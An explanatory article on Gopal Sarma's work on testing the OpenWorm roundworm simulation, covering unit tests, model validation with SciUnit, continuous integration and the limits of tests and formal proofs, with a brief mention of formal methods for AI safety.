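# Gopal Sarma on software testing in biological simulation and formal methods for safe AI

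## What does it mean for scientific software to be correct?

The researcher Gopal P. Sarma has written about the reliability of software in computational biology and artificial intelligence. His main paper on biology, *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016), describes how OpenWorm, an open project to simulate a roundworm, tests its code, data and models. He was then at Emory University's School of Medicine and the OpenWorm Foundation, a non-profit. Starting with *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), written with Nick Hay, Sarma also argued that formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and reasoning about its behaviour, could help to make AI safe. By 2021 he was at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research centre, which hosted a workshop that year on verified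 software in biology and medicine. *Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer* (2021) contains the workshop's recommendations.

Both bodies of work concern how to know that a program is correct. Scientific software can be correct in one sense but badly wrong in another.

### The worm and the project

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which lives in soil and eats bacteria, is among the most studied animals in biology. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. According to the OpenWorm project's own history, the software engineers Giovanni Idili and Matteo Cantarelli talked about simulating the worm in about 2007, but did not pursue the idea then because they had no background in neuroscience or computational biology. On 1 January 2010, Idili announced on Twitter a new year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. He, Cantarelli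 and Stephen Larson started the project a year later.

*The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) says that OpenWorm's first long-term goal was to reproduce the behaviour of the normal, wild-type worm in a variety of environments. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) had described the plan as a framework for building a family of worm models. One module simulates the electrical activity of the nervous system. Another simulates the physics of soft tissue and the liquid around the body, so that simulated nerve signals can contract simulated muscles and the worm can crawl or swim.

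This takes a great deal of code. In 2016 OpenWorm had over fifty contributors from sixteen countries and hundreds of thousands of lines of code in more than forty-five separately managed sub-repositories. Two years later, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported in *OpenWorm* that the project had over ninety contributors, 63 repositories and 8.6 million lines in 51 programming languages, though the two line counts may well differ in what they include. Most contributors were volunteers, many of whom made small, occasional contributions, and the project had no central funding. OpenWorm's *Board of Directors* page lists Sarma among its senior contributors. The project is still active, and OpenWorm reports that it is investigating the use of large language models to constrain and validate models of the worm.

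A simulation of a whole animal would be hard to check even if its code were short. Szigeti and colleagues point out that no single level of detail suits every part of a biological model. In one type of worm neuron, called RIA, calcium signals inside parts of the cell encode head movement, so a model that treats the neuron as a single point loses information the worm uses. For other neurons the simplification may be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The animal's parts also affect one another through chemistry, not just wiring. A real worm uses a dopamine circuit to change speed when it finds food, but the early OpenWorm simulations had no dopamine. If a simulated worm fails to change speed near food, the cause might be a bug, a badly chosen parameter or a process missing from the model, and the worm's behavior alone doesn't show which.

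The criterion for success is also ambiguous. OpenWorm's purpose is to explain how behaviour arises from physiology, but one could in principle program a worm-shaped object to wriggle convincingly without simulating any physiology. For this reason Szigeti and colleagues call a match in behaviour "necessary, but not sufficient". A match is also hard to establish, because no measurement captures everything a worm does under all conditions. The large behavioural database the project meant to use held recordings only of worms browsing on a layer of bacteria.

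The computer scientist David Harel proposed a test, modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, to get around the missing measurement. An expert chooses an experiment and receives unlabelled results from a real worm and a simulated one. If the expert cannot reliably tell which is which, the model passes for those conditions. A pass is provisional, because a later discovery about the worm could reveal a difference. OpenWorm offered technical support to any group that wanted to try the test, but did not plan to run it itself.

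### Code, model and proof

A small invented example separates the possible meanings of "correct". Suppose a program contains a model of an ion channel, a protein pore through which charged atoms cross the membrane of a cell. A standard equation gives the current as

I = g(V − E)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which the current stops, and g is the conductance, a measure of how easily the ions pass. With g at 2 nanosiemens, V at −20 millivolts and E at −70 millivolts, the current should be 2 × 50 = 100 picoamperes.

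A programmer who types a plus sign instead of the minus will get −180. Anyone who runs the function on these values and compares the answer with 100 will find this fault in the code. Sarma and colleagues call this kind of check a *verification test* because it tests that the code works as intended.

Now suppose the programmer corrects the sign, and a laboratory then records 40 picoamperes from the real channel at the same voltage. The code does exactly what its author meant it to do. Either the conductance is wrong or the equation is too simple for this channel, and reading the code won't reveal which. That requires comparing the model's output with experimental data, which the 2016 paper calls a *model validation test*. The paper also describes tests of the project's stored data, for four kinds of test in all. The parts of a simulation can run together as software before the model is detailed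 enough for research, as OpenWorm's own simulation shows. In 2018 its simulated nervous system could already drive movement in the simulated body, but Sarma and colleagues judged the level of detail still inadequate for biological research, with much of the work of fitting ion-channel models to data left to do.

The code gave 100 for one set of values, but it might still go wrong for values nobody has tried. *Formal verification* means proving that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. People usually construct these proofs with a theorem prover, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks each step. Some provers, such as Z3, search for proofs automatically. For the ion channel, the specification would need to state how much error to allow as well as the textbook equation, because computers round their results. But the proof would not account for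 the laboratory's 40 picoamperes, because a program can compute g(V − E) correctly for all values and still have the wrong g.

A proof that the model matches the animal would need a precise statement about both, and there is none for the worm. A mathematician could prove that the model stays within some distance of a published curve of current against voltage. But that curve rests on a limited number of recordings from particular cells, and more experiments would be needed to find out whether it holds for other worms.

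The word "verification" causes confusion because two communities use it differently. Engineers and modellers commonly distinguish verification, which checks that a program does what its builders intended, from validation, which checks that what they intended suits the world. Sarma and colleagues (2016) follow this usage loosely, since they also write that model validation tests "verify" a model's agreement with experiment. In formal methods, verifying a program means proving something about it. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to software testing, calls seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, "verified" in this sense. Both kinds of verification compare a program with a specification, but a verification test does so on chosen examples, while formal verification covers every input.

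### The sorting function

Whether a program is correct depends on its *specification*, the statement of what it must do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a list. It must return numbers in order from smallest to largest, and strings (pieces of text) in lexicographic order, roughly that of a dictionary. If the list is empty, it must return an empty list without an error. If the input is not a list, or is a list that mixes numbers with text, it must return a fixed error message. In *test-driven development*, programmers write a specification like this one and its tests before they write the code.

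A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks whether the output is as expected. For sorting, the paper's prose suggests giving the function a list of numbers and checking that each element of the output is less than or equal to the next. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would pass this test. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, it returns an empty list, which has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. The same happens with every other input, so even a million random trials would not expose the fault.

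A proof that each element of the output is less than or equal to the next, for every input, would also be useless as evidence that the function sorts. The function always returns an empty list, which has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order, so a theorem prover would correctly accept the proof.

What the check lacks is a second condition: the output must contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as it occurs there. Write x for the input and y for the output, with elements y₁ to yₘ. The full requirement for numbers is then

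- y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ, and
- for every value v, v occurs in y as many times as it occurs in x.

For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, four possible outputs fare as follows.

| Output | In order? | Same elements, same number of times? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 2, 1 | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |

The number of times each value appears matters because, if the condition required only that the same values appear somewhere in the output, 1, 2, 3 would pass even though a 1 is missing. Together, the two conditions allow only one output for any list of numbers, so two functions that satisfy them for every input must always return the same output. They may still differ in speed. A function that tried every arrangement of the list until it found the ordered one would meet the specification, but on a long list it would take longer than a human lifetime.

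The sample code in the 2016 paper is stricter than its prose. Its test for numbers shuffles the integers from 0 to 99,999 and compares the function's output with the original ordered list. This implicitly checks both conditions, so the always-empty function fails. That function passes only one of the sample's five tests, the one for the empty list. A function that sorts properly but discards repeated values would still pass the number test, because the test list contains no repeats.

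The test code also contains a mistake. Python's shuffle function rearranges a list in place and returns nothing, so the variable meant to hold the shuffled list holds `None`, Python's empty value. A sorter that follows the specification would respond with the error message for inputs that are not lists, and so fail the test. This is a small mistake in a tutorial and easy to fix, but tests are programs too, and one can fail because the test itself is wrong.

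Another of the paper's introductory examples tests a multiplication function by checking that `multiply(3, 5)` equals 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3. The expected answer is exact, but a function that always returns 15 would pass because the test tries only one input. The check on neighbouring elements had a different weakness, since it was too loose however many inputs one tried. Formal verification solves only the problem of too few inputs. Donaldson cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A proof does show their absence, provided that "bug" means a departure from the written specification.

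Testers can avoid writing out the conditions by comparing a new program with an old one that people trust. Sarma and colleagues suggest this for sorting, where reliable implementations are easy to find. No trusted simulation of a worm exists, so the project has to take its expected answers from the experimental literature.

### The price of a proof

Proofs cover every input, but a project like OpenWorm relied on tests largely because proofs take so much work to write and maintain. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and Donaldson reports that its main proofs run to around 165,000 lines, or about nineteen per line of code. At that ratio, even 200,000 lines of simulation code would need nearly four million lines of proof. Proofs also need repair when the program changes. Re-verifying the kernel after the seL4 team added one feature took around a person-year. OpenWorm's volunteers came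 and went, and their code changed constantly, so they could not have sustained that work in 2016.

Formal proofs now take much less work to write. Donaldson regards the leading AI models of late 2025 as far better at writing them than earlier models, and an ordinary, non-AI program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled code (the machine-level form that a computer runs). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The theorems concern security, so a library that satisfies them can still return a wrong answer, just as the function whose output is always empty still meets the requirement that its output be in order.

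## How did Sarma and his colleagues test a simulated worm?

OpenWorm's developers had no trusted simulation to compare theirs with, so they wrote many small checks on its code, its data and individual parts such as ion channels. Sarma and colleagues described these checks in an August 2015 preprint and, a year later, in the journal *F1000Research*. Gopal Sarma and Travis Jacobs, who share first authorship, wrote the paper with Mark Watts, Vahid Ghayoomie, Stephen Larson and Richard Gerkin. All six contributed to the project's testing framework. They wrote for computational biologists with little experience of large software projects, and most of the paper's examples are a few lines long.

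### Checks on code and data

Most of the examples come from PyOpenWorm, a Python library that holds facts about the worm's anatomy for the rest of the project. *Verification tests* check that the library works as software. One looks up the neuron AVAL twice and checks that both lookups return the same identifier. Another saves AVAL's type as "interneuron" (a neuron that connects other neurons) and checks that the database returns the same word. Elsewhere in the project, verification tests check that functions produce the right error messages for bad input, or that their names follow a convention that helps automated tools process the code.

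These tests don't depend on biology. In the 2015 preprint, Sarma and colleagues ran the double lookup on a neuron called "boots", which no worm has, and it worked as well for this purpose as the real neuron AVAL. The database would also pass the second test if a programmer stored the wrong type for a neuron and got the same wrong type back.

*Data integrity tests* check the sources of facts. The developers wanted every fact in PyOpenWorm to have a reference, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), which is a permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. The sample test goes through the database's evidence records. If a record has a DOI, the test requests the matching web address and checks whether the server returns status code 200, which means the request succeeded. If there is no DOI, the test tries an ordinary web address instead, and a record with neither fails. A single bad record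 fails the whole test. The test can catch a mistyped DOI without anyone opening hundreds of papers, but someone still has to read a paper to know whether it supports the fact.

*Biological integrity tests* compare stored values with established facts about the worm. One checks that PyOpenWorm's network has exactly 302 neurons. Another checks that the neuron AVAL has 90 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical signal to another cell. If a volunteer imported a new table of neurons and lost a row, the count would drop to 301 and the first test would fail, even though the code ran without errors and every remaining fact had a working reference. In the preprint, Sarma and colleagues classed both as data integrity tests. The separate category in the 2016 version is an improvement, because a value can have a good reference and still be wrong if someone copied it incorrectly.

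An ordinary unit test can check a count of neurons, which is either right or wrong. But no simulation will reproduce a measured electric current exactly, so *model validation tests* measure how far a model is from the data and check whether the difference is within a limit.

### Testing an ion channel

The paper's example of a model validation test concerns EGL-19, a channel that lets calcium into the worm's muscle cells. In *The L-type voltage-dependent Ca2+ channel EGL-19 controls body wall muscle function* (2002), Jospin, Jacquemond and colleagues recorded calcium currents from these cells after blocking the potassium channels that would have masked those currents. A *current-voltage curve* plots the current against the voltage across the membrane. The test compares the published curve with the model's in five steps.

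1. The program loads the EGL-19 model from a file in NeuroML, a standard format for models of neurons and their parts.
2. It fetches the published measurements from ChannelWorm, OpenWorm's collection of ion-channel data, using the paper's DOI and a figure number.
3. It runs the model at a series of voltages and records the current at each.
4. It calculates a score for the distance between the two curves.
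5. It turns the score into a pass or a fail by comparing it with a limit.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using the area between the curves as the score. The numbers below are invented to show how this would work. They are currents divided by the cell's capacitance, in amperes per farad (A/F), to make large and small cells comparable. Negative numbers mean current flows into the cell.

| Voltage (mV) | Data (A/F) | Model A (A/F) | Model B (A/F) |
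|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −20 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| 0 | −6 | −5 | −3 |
| 20 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| 40 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A differs from the data by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the points are joined by straight lines, the area over each 20-millivolt interval is 20 times the average of the differences at its two ends. The four intervals give 10 + 20 + 20 + 10 = 60. The same calculation for the area between the data curve and zero gives 50 + 100 + 100 + 50 = 300, so the model deviates by 60/300, or 20%. It fails with a tolerance of 15% and passes with a tolerance of 25%, so readers need to know the tolerance to interpret a report that a model "passed".

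Model B matches the data everywhere except at 0 millivolts, where it is off by 3. The area is 60 and the deviation 20%, the same as for Model A, whose error is small and even. But Model B is arguably much worse, because it gives only half the current at the voltage where the real channel carries the most, and its curve has two dips where the data have one.

The paper's code uses a different score, which comes from a test named `IVCurvePeakTest` in NeuronUnit, a library for testing models of neurons and ion channels. The current through a channel changes over time after each change of voltage. "Peak" in the name refers to the peak current at each voltage, so the test still compares whole curves. It interpolates both curves at 100 evenly spaced voltages, squares the difference at each one and adds up the squares. Squaring makes large errors count for more. Using only the five voltages in the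 table, Model A would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and Model B would score 3² = 9.

The EGL-19 model failed. Sarma and colleagues print the plot of the two mismatched curves to show what a developer sees after a failure. In NeuronUnit's documentation, the same example has a score of 3.151 square picoamperes, and the library's code sets the limit for a pass at 1.0.

That score depends partly on an assumed capacitance that nobody measured. The published data are in amperes per farad but the simulation produces current, so the example multiplies the data by 10⁻¹³ farads, which turns −6 A/F into −0.6 picoamperes. This value is described in a code comment as "an arbitrary scaling factor". Doubling it would double every data point without moving the model's curve, which would change the score and might change the verdict. NeuronUnit has an option, off by default, that first rescales the model's curve to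 fit the data as closely as possible, so that the test compares only the curves' shapes.

The listing includes the label `ca_boyle`, apparently after Jordan Boyle, who built a muscle model with Netta Cohen that OpenWorm adapted. *The Role of Body Wall Muscles in C. elegans Locomotion* (2007) describes how Boyle and Cohen used an evolutionary algorithm to fit the model's 29 parameters to recordings that included the calcium currents of Jospin and colleagues. If OpenWorm's EGL-19 file comes from that model, the test compared it with data Boyle and Cohen had already used to tune it. Boyle and Cohen reported a close match, so the failure more likely came from the conversion to a new format, or from the assumed capacitance, than from anything new about the worm.

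After a failure, the developers must find the cause and either change the parameters or revise the model. OpenWorm's *Muscle-Neuron-Channel Integration* describes a plan to automate the parameter changes. A program called Neurotune adjusts the parameters, then the project simulates the channel and tests it again, repeating the process if necessary. A channel that passes goes into the database for use in models of whole muscle cells and neurons. After enough rounds, a pass may show only that the equations are flexible enough to reproduce this one curve. Finding out more would require recordings that were not used in the tuning.

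### Why the test doesn't look inside the model

A scientist could do all this with a short script that runs a particular simulator, reads the membrane potential from a column in the output file and compares it with the data. Sarma and his colleagues accept that such scripts can be adequate in simple cases, but object to them in a large project with many contributors. A newcomer has trouble telling what the script tests, because the scientific comparison is mixed up with the details of one simulator. The script also won't work on a model built in another way, and someone has to update it whenever the model's internal workings change.

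OpenWorm avoided these problems with SciUnit, a Python package that Gerkin had helped to create. In SciUnit, a test interacts with a model only through *capabilities*, which are named lists of things a model can do. One capability in NeuronUnit is `ProducesMembranePotential`. A model with this capability must have a function, `get_membrane_potential`, that returns the voltage over time in a standard format. The test uses only the returned voltage, so one model might run a long simulation to get it and another might read it from a file.

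SciUnit's `judge` function runs the test. It first checks that the model declares the capabilities the test requires. It then gets a prediction from the model, compares it with the observation, and stores the score together with the model, the test and the data. NeuronUnit's documentation includes a toy test of a neuron's average voltage, with a measured mean of −60 millivolts and a standard deviation of 3.5. The score is the difference between the predicted and measured means divided by the standard deviation, so a model with a mean of −53 millivolts would score 7/3.5 = 2.

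A model that lacks a required capability gets a blank score instead of a failing one. A model of a single channel, for example, has no spikes, so a failing grade on a test of spike width would be misleading. But `judge` checks only whether the model declares a capability, not whether the programmer implemented it correctly. A function that returned the voltage of the wrong cell would still produce a score, so validation depends on verification tests to catch such errors first.

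This arrangement lets developers run one test on many models. NeuronUnit gives an example with two models of the granule cell, a small neuron in the cerebellum. On the same test of resting voltage, one was 4.92 standard deviations from the experimental mean and the other 0.88. In *Multiscale model validation with SciUnit*, Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook (2018) later applied the approach to OpenWorm models at several scales.

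Dictus, Subert and colleagues (2026), in *pyRMV*, dispute how well the separation works in practice. They argue that SciUnit's capabilities are hard to reuse because developers often design them around one experiment and one kind of model. For example, tests that calculate a neuron's firing rate from the times of its individual spikes can't be used on a model that predicts the rate directly, without simulating spikes. Their own library, pyRMV, requests the firing rate itself and lets the model's developer decide how to produce it. But each developer may then have to write their own conversion from spikes to rates, and some experiments have biases that a fair comparison must simulate anyway.

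The ion-channel test supports the complaint. It requires a NeuronUnit capability that consists of steps for building and running a simulation from a NeuroML file. Someone with a channel model in another format would have to write equivalent steps before using the test, although the test ultimately needs only a list of voltages and currents. The test's programmers chose this design, and Dictus and colleagues acknowledge that SciUnit doesn't require it. A capability that required only a current-voltage curve would have worked with more models.

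### Running the tests on every change

Tests help only if people run them, and in a volunteer project some people will forget. OpenWorm therefore used *continuous integration*, which means automatically rebuilding a project and rerunning its tests whenever someone contributes a change. In 2016 it relied on Travis CI, a free service that monitored the project's code on the website GitHub, built the entire project from scratch on a remote machine, and ran all the tests. If any failed, the system rejected the change, and the developer had to fix the fault and resubmit.

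The test that requires 302 neurons would stop a change that lost a row from the table of neurons before it reached anyone else, even if the volunteer who made the change had never heard of the test. Building from scratch also catches missing requirements, another common problem. A program may run on its author's computer only because the author installed a library years ago and forgot about it. On an empty machine, the build fails until someone adds that library to the list of requirements.

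Sarma and colleagues wanted model validation to run automatically too. A model in a research paper doesn't change after publication, but OpenWorm's developers kept changing the models in their simulation, and any parameter change could spoil a previously good fit. Developers can set a SciUnit test to return true or false so that it runs alongside the ordinary unit tests.

However, continuous integration conflicts with test-driven development. If programmers write the tests first, every test fails at the start, and the system rejects all their work. Testing tools let them avoid this by marking a test to be skipped, so it doesn't run, or as an *expected failure*, so it runs but its failure doesn't block the change. OpenWorm used both methods extensively. In PyOpenWorm, contributors often wrote data integrity tests before anyone had collected the data, then skipped them until the data arrived.

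The skipped tests then serve as a list of work to do, and Sarma and colleagues suggest measuring progress by the fraction of tests passed. This fraction can mislead because it depends on which tests people have written so far. If a project passes 40 of 50 tests and someone adds 50 more for a muscle model that doesn't exist yet, the fraction falls from 80% to 40% although nothing has got worse. A project could also get a higher fraction by leaving out ambitious tests.

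*Test coverage* is another such number. Sarma and his colleagues define it as the percentage of functions in a code base that the tests exercise, and report roughly 73% for PyOpenWorm. If 73 of 100 functions have tests and a contributor adds ten more without any, coverage drops to 73 of 110, or about 66%. They suggest displaying the figure on the project's homepage, but warn against reading much into precise values because there is no rigorous measure of what makes a test adequate. For example, a function would count as covered by their multiplication test, which checks only 3 × 5. The 73% also applies only to the library of facts, so it doesn't show how much of the simulation had tests.

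Useless tests mostly just slow the suite down, but Sarma and his colleagues consider overly specific tests harmful because they fix details that developers should be free to change. Suppose a test required AVAL's identifier to be the exact string "neuron-0017". If a developer later adopted a better numbering scheme, the system would reject the change even though the database still worked correctly. The paper's own test, which requires only that two lookups agree, would still pass. Writing a test at the right level of detail takes some knowledge of the code, and Sarma and his colleagues caution that tests written from the specification alone can be inadequate.

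### Checklists

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unit testing is better understood as a "cultural practice" than as a sophisticated technical tool. They compare it to the checklists used in medicine, aviation and construction. Pilots know every item on their checklists, but they use them because people forget things they know. Similarly, any worm biologist knows that the animal has 302 neurons, but nobody would recount the neurons in the database by hand after every code change.

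The analogy is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of whether testing saved OpenWorm time or reduced its errors. The 2015 preprint included a graph, which Sarma and colleagues labelled as hypothetical, showing development time rising more slowly with project size when programmers write unit tests. In the journal version, they replaced it with a diagram of the project's modules and their testing tools. They concede in both versions that for very small projects, writing tests takes more time than it saves.

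The tests can run automatically, but people have to write and update them, and OpenWorm couldn't order its volunteers to do either. Sarma and his colleagues therefore advise against forcing test-driven development on developers, who would then see it as a bureaucratic hurdle.

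## What could these tests show about the worm model, and what could they not?

*F1000Research* publishes papers first and reviews them in public afterwards. Within three weeks, three reviewers had reported on the testing paper by Sarma and colleagues. Andrew Davison, of the French National Center for Scientific Research, and Robert Cannon, of the company Textensor, approved it. Christian Roessert, of the Blue Brain Project, praised its clear examples but approved it with reservations, the journal's verdict for papers that need changes. Sarma and colleagues did not publish a second version, so the mistakes in their sample tests are still there.

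### Tests that fail a correct program

The shuffling mistake in the paper's number test also occurs in its string test, so neither test gives the function a list to sort. The string test also reads a dictionary file into a list called `words` and then sets `sorted_words = words`. In Python this gives the same list a second name instead of copying it, so shuffling `words` scrambles the expected answer too. If someone fixed only the first mistake, by giving the function the shuffled list, a sorter that returned a new, ordered list would fail, but a function that returned its input unchanged would pass.

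Two more tests check the error message, which ends with the word "strings" in the specification. The tests search for a pattern with a full stop after that word, and in this kind of pattern a full stop stands for any single character. A message that follows the specification exactly has no character there, so it doesn't match. A sorter that met the whole specification would therefore pass only one of the five tests, no more than the function that always returns an empty list.

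Anyone who ran these tests on a working sorter would see four failures and suspect the tests. A mistake in a test of the worm model is harder to find because there is no correct worm model to run the test on. But some checks need no correct answer. In a comment on the paper, James Bassingthwaighte of the University of Washington pointed to work on software that balances the units in a model automatically. This kind of check would catch a voltage added to a current, but not a plus sign typed instead of the minus in g(V − E), because V + E is also a voltage.

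### The simulation in 2018

*Towards systematic, data-driven validation of a collaborative, multi-scale model of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook, 2018) describes OpenWorm models at the subcellular, cellular, network and behavioural scales. In a conference abstract on this work, Gerkin and colleagues list SciUnit tests for ion channels, neurons and the movement of the whole animal, but none for the network that connects the neurons to the movement. They also write that running the tests continuously ensures that development converges towards agreement with the real worm. This claim is too strong, because tests can alert developers to a poor fit without showing them how to improve it.

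The overview that Sarma led in the same year describes the tests for ion channels as work in progress. A lack of data was a major obstacle. Sarma, Lee and colleagues found that patch-clamp recordings, which measure the current through a cell's membrane with an electrode, existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. They had to model the others on similar channels in other organisms, and had no worm recordings to test those models against.

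A program called c302 simulated the neurons and muscles. It sent the muscles' calcium levels to Sibernetic, the physics engine that moved the body. Sibernetic sent nothing back, so the simulated neurons received no information about the worm's posture or surroundings. The developers also set the neurons' activity by hand, so even if the simulated worm had moved just like a real one, that would have been very little evidence about how a nervous system produces crawling. It would have been evidence for the models of muscle and body.

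*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still calls the one-way flow a critical limitation of OpenWorm, citing the 2018 overview. It reports that the simulation can show basic locomotion but not the worm's full range of behaviour, such as learning or moving towards chemicals. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2024 partly from OpenWorm's cell models and 3D body, does have feedback from the body and its surroundings. It simulates 136 neurons, and its worm follows a chemical signal in a zigzag.

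### Is crawling enough?

Szigeti and colleagues argued in 2014 that the nervous system's function is, to a close approximation, to produce behaviour. On this view, a model that omits some processes but behaves like the worm has captured the important aspects of that function. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), a design document for validating the simulation, gives more weight to the model's internal workings. It warns that a model can move correctly for the wrong reasons, because errors in different parameters can cancel out.

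For example, suppose that a muscle's contraction equals its strength times the nerve signal it receives, and that the strength and signal are both 1 in the real worm. A model with a strength of 0.5 and a signal of 2 produces the same contraction, so the simulated worm crawls normally. If a drug adds 1 to the signal, the real contraction rises to 1 × 2 = 2, but the model's rises only to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so a biologist using the model would underestimate the drug's effect.

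In this example, the error shows up in behaviour once someone simulates the drug. A model that behaved like the worm under every drug, mutation and injury could contain few such errors, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But the project has behavioural data for only a limited range of conditions, and measurements inside the animal can reveal errors that those data do not. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. OpenWorm needs an emulation to explain behaviour through physiology, so the 2026 standard suits its purpose better.

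### The 2026 plan

OpenWorm credits the 2016 paper with the idea behind the plan, that validating a model is a form of testing. It intends to run the tests on every proposed change, and some failures would block the change. The table uses the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

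| Level | What OpenWorm would compare | Main threshold | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | Voltages, currents and calcium | Within 20%, with separate limits for some measurements | Warning |
| Circuit | Relationships between the activity of 302 neurons | r above 0.5 | Blocks the change |
| Neuropeptides | Difference between normal worms and a mutant that lacks these chemical signals | r above 0.3 | Blocks the change once the model includes neuropeptides |
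| Movement | Speed, wavelength, frequency, amplitude and gait | Within 15% of the average worm | Blocks the change |
| Perturbations | Effects of removing neurons, channels or genes | Right direction in 70% of cases, size within 30% | Advisory at first |

Most of this testing is still at the design stage. OpenWorm's *DD010* lists nearly all the validation scripts as "to be created". According to OpenWorm's *How We Know It's Working*, scripts for the single-cell tests exist but don't run automatically. The movement test can't run because it relies on analysis software that nobody had updated since January 2020 and that doesn't work with Python 3.12. The script that would extract the worm's path from the roughly 100,000 particles in the physics engine is also unwritten, according to *DD002*.

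Elsewhere in its documentation, however, OpenWorm describes its core models as "WORKING and VALIDATED", with speed, wavelength and frequency within 15% of real worms. In the same place, it mentions simulations of 15 milliseconds. A real worm takes about two seconds per body wave, so 15 milliseconds covers less than 1% of a wave, too little to measure its frequency. *DD010* allows about five seconds for the movement test. The claim looks premature unless OpenWorm has longer runs to support it.

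The single-cell tests are also short of data, because only about seven of the worm's 118 neuron classes have detailed electrical recordings. For the rest, OpenWorm plans to check that each model neuron's largest currents belong to the channels whose genes that neuron expresses most strongly. But the plan also uses gene expression to set the strength of those channels in the model. Agreement would therefore mostly show that the developers had applied their method correctly, so the check is closer to verification than to validation.

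### What a pass depends on

The choice of statistic can decide whether a model passes. For a neuron's current-voltage curve, OpenWorm proposes requiring a correlation above 0.8. In the earlier ion-channel example, the invented calcium currents were −1, −4, −6, −4 and −1 A/F at voltages from −40 to 40 millivolts. A model that produced exactly half the current at every voltage would have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. It would fail badly on area error, because the area between its curve and the data is 50% of the area under the data. Model B, which had only one wrong value and an area error of 20%, has a correlation of 0.79 and narrowly fails the correlation test.

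The choice of data matters as much. For the circuit test, the developers would simulate 60 seconds of spontaneous activity and calculate how strongly each pair of neurons' calcium signals correlate. They would then measure how well this table of correlations matches one from real worms, again using correlation. OpenWorm describes the real data, which come from Randi and colleagues (2023), as correlations during spontaneous activity. But the planned code downloads their "signal propagation atlas", which records how neurons respond when experimenters stimulate other neurons with light. Stimulating neuron A may strongly affect B even if stimulating B does nothing to A, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions. The test would therefore compare two different quantities, so even a perfect model could score poorly.

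A wrong target could also mislead developers. In *How We Know It's Working*, OpenWorm gives the wavelength of a real worm's body wave as about 1.5 millimetres. An adult worm is about 1 millimetre long and its body forms more than one wave when it crawls, so the figure is probably a mistake or a value for swimming. If developers used it in the movement test, a simulated worm that crawled properly would fail.

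OpenWorm gives reasons for its tolerances. It set the threshold for the circuit test at a correlation of 0.5 because separate recordings of real worms correlate with one another at only 0.6 to 0.8, and it describes a model above 0.5 as approaching the limit of the data. That description is generous, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that one set of numbers accounts for in another with a straight-line fit. A model that scores 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation in a real recording, while a second real recording accounts for 36% to 64%.

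The 15% limit on movement is based on variation between animals. Among normal worms, measurements such as speed typically have a standard deviation of 15–25% of the average. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, about a third of real worms would fail on speed alone. But the average of a hundred worms would be uncertain by only 1.5%, so an experimenter could easily tell that a model was 14% too slow. A pass would therefore show only that the simulated worm's movement is within the ordinary range for individuals, not that it matches the average.

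### Tuning a model to its test

An extreme example shows how little a pass can mean after tuning. The following equation fits all five of the invented calcium currents exactly:

I = −6 + 2.25u² − 0.25u⁴, where u = V/20

The equation passes through the points only because it has enough adjustable numbers, and it contains no biology. At 60 millivolts it predicts a current of −6, as large as the peak, although the measured current had already shrunk to −1 by 40 millivolts. Checking the equation against one more measurement, kept out of the fitting, would probably show that it is useless.

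OpenWorm recognises part of this problem in *DD010*, which tells developers to set thresholds before they see a model's results and describes loosening a threshold to help a poorly performing model as "data-fitting, not validation". But it also proposes letting a program adjust the simulated body's physical properties to bring its movement closer to the targets used in the test. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the movement test would then no longer be independent evidence for it.

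For BAAIWorm, Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076 between the model's table of neural correlations and one from calcium imaging. The square root is about 0.28, a sizeable typical error for correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Zhao and colleagues had also chosen the properties of the model's synapses to reproduce observed neural activity, so the error largely measures how well the fitting worked.

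Researchers can set some data aside for testing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues (2024), who trained neural networks on the first half of recordings from worms and tested them on the second half. This guards against memorisation, but both halves come from the same animals. OpenWorm's planned neuropeptide test could be more demanding if developers tuned the model only on normal worms, then switched off its neuropeptides and compared the change with the one in the mutant.

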